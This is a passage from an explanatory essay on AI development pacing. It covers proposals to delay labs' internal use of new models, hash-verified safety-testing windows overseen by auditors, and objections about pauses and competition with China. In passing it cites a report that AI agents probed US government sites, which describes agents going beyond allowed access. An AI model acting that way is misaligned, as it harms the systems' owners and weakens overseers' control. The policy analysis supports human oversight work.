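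Neither comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. If longer waits kept adding about two days of delay for each day of waiting, a wait of about six months would add a year. The AI Futures Project has floated a rule that only AIs trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. By the same rough extrapolation, that would add about a year and a half. All these figures rest on the assumptions of one speculative model, but whatever its details, a short wait does little because a lab loses little by using last month's AI for a few more weeks if it is almost as good as the new one.

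A wait would still help the balance of power, because rivals, governments and defenders could catch up before the leader used its newest model to speed up its research. It wouldn't increase misuse, because outsiders wouldn't get the model. But Anthropic's commitment covers only research aimed at improving future models, so it wouldn't prevent a chief executive from using the newest model to plan a coup from the first day.

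A stricter version would close that loophole. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a lab send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, because problems such as agents working in swarms take longer to find. Labs could keep training the model in the meantime. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example if a harmful model were already causing damage and the new one could stop it.

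The hash would prove that the weights existed on a given day, but the auditor would need access to the lab's records to confirm that nobody had used them. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs have not given embedded evaluators the employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

### Objections to slowing down

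Critics who want AI development to stop entirely think Amodei avoids the main question. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this is an objection only to a unilateral pause, and asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes labs can build AI safely, or of how Anthropic would recognise that it couldn't.

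Others think any slowdown by American labs would help China. Donald Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A four-month delay would use up more than half of the average American lead of seven months if Chinese labs kept to their old pace, but they would probably slow down too, because they learn so much from American models. Amodei would protect the lead with controls on chip exports and measures against model theft and copying (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

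These measures make a slowdown easier for Washington to accept but harder for Beijing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A slowdown that binds only American labs would narrow the United States' lead over China, while one that also restricts China's access to chips could widen it.

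Alberto also mentions the suspicion that Amodei's essay was marketing for Anthropic's share listing. That could explain an essay, but it explains less well the delay of a flagship model just after the listing, when investors were watching for growth. The 14-day wait is much weaker evidence of sincerity than the flagship delay, because Anthropic gives up so little by waiting.
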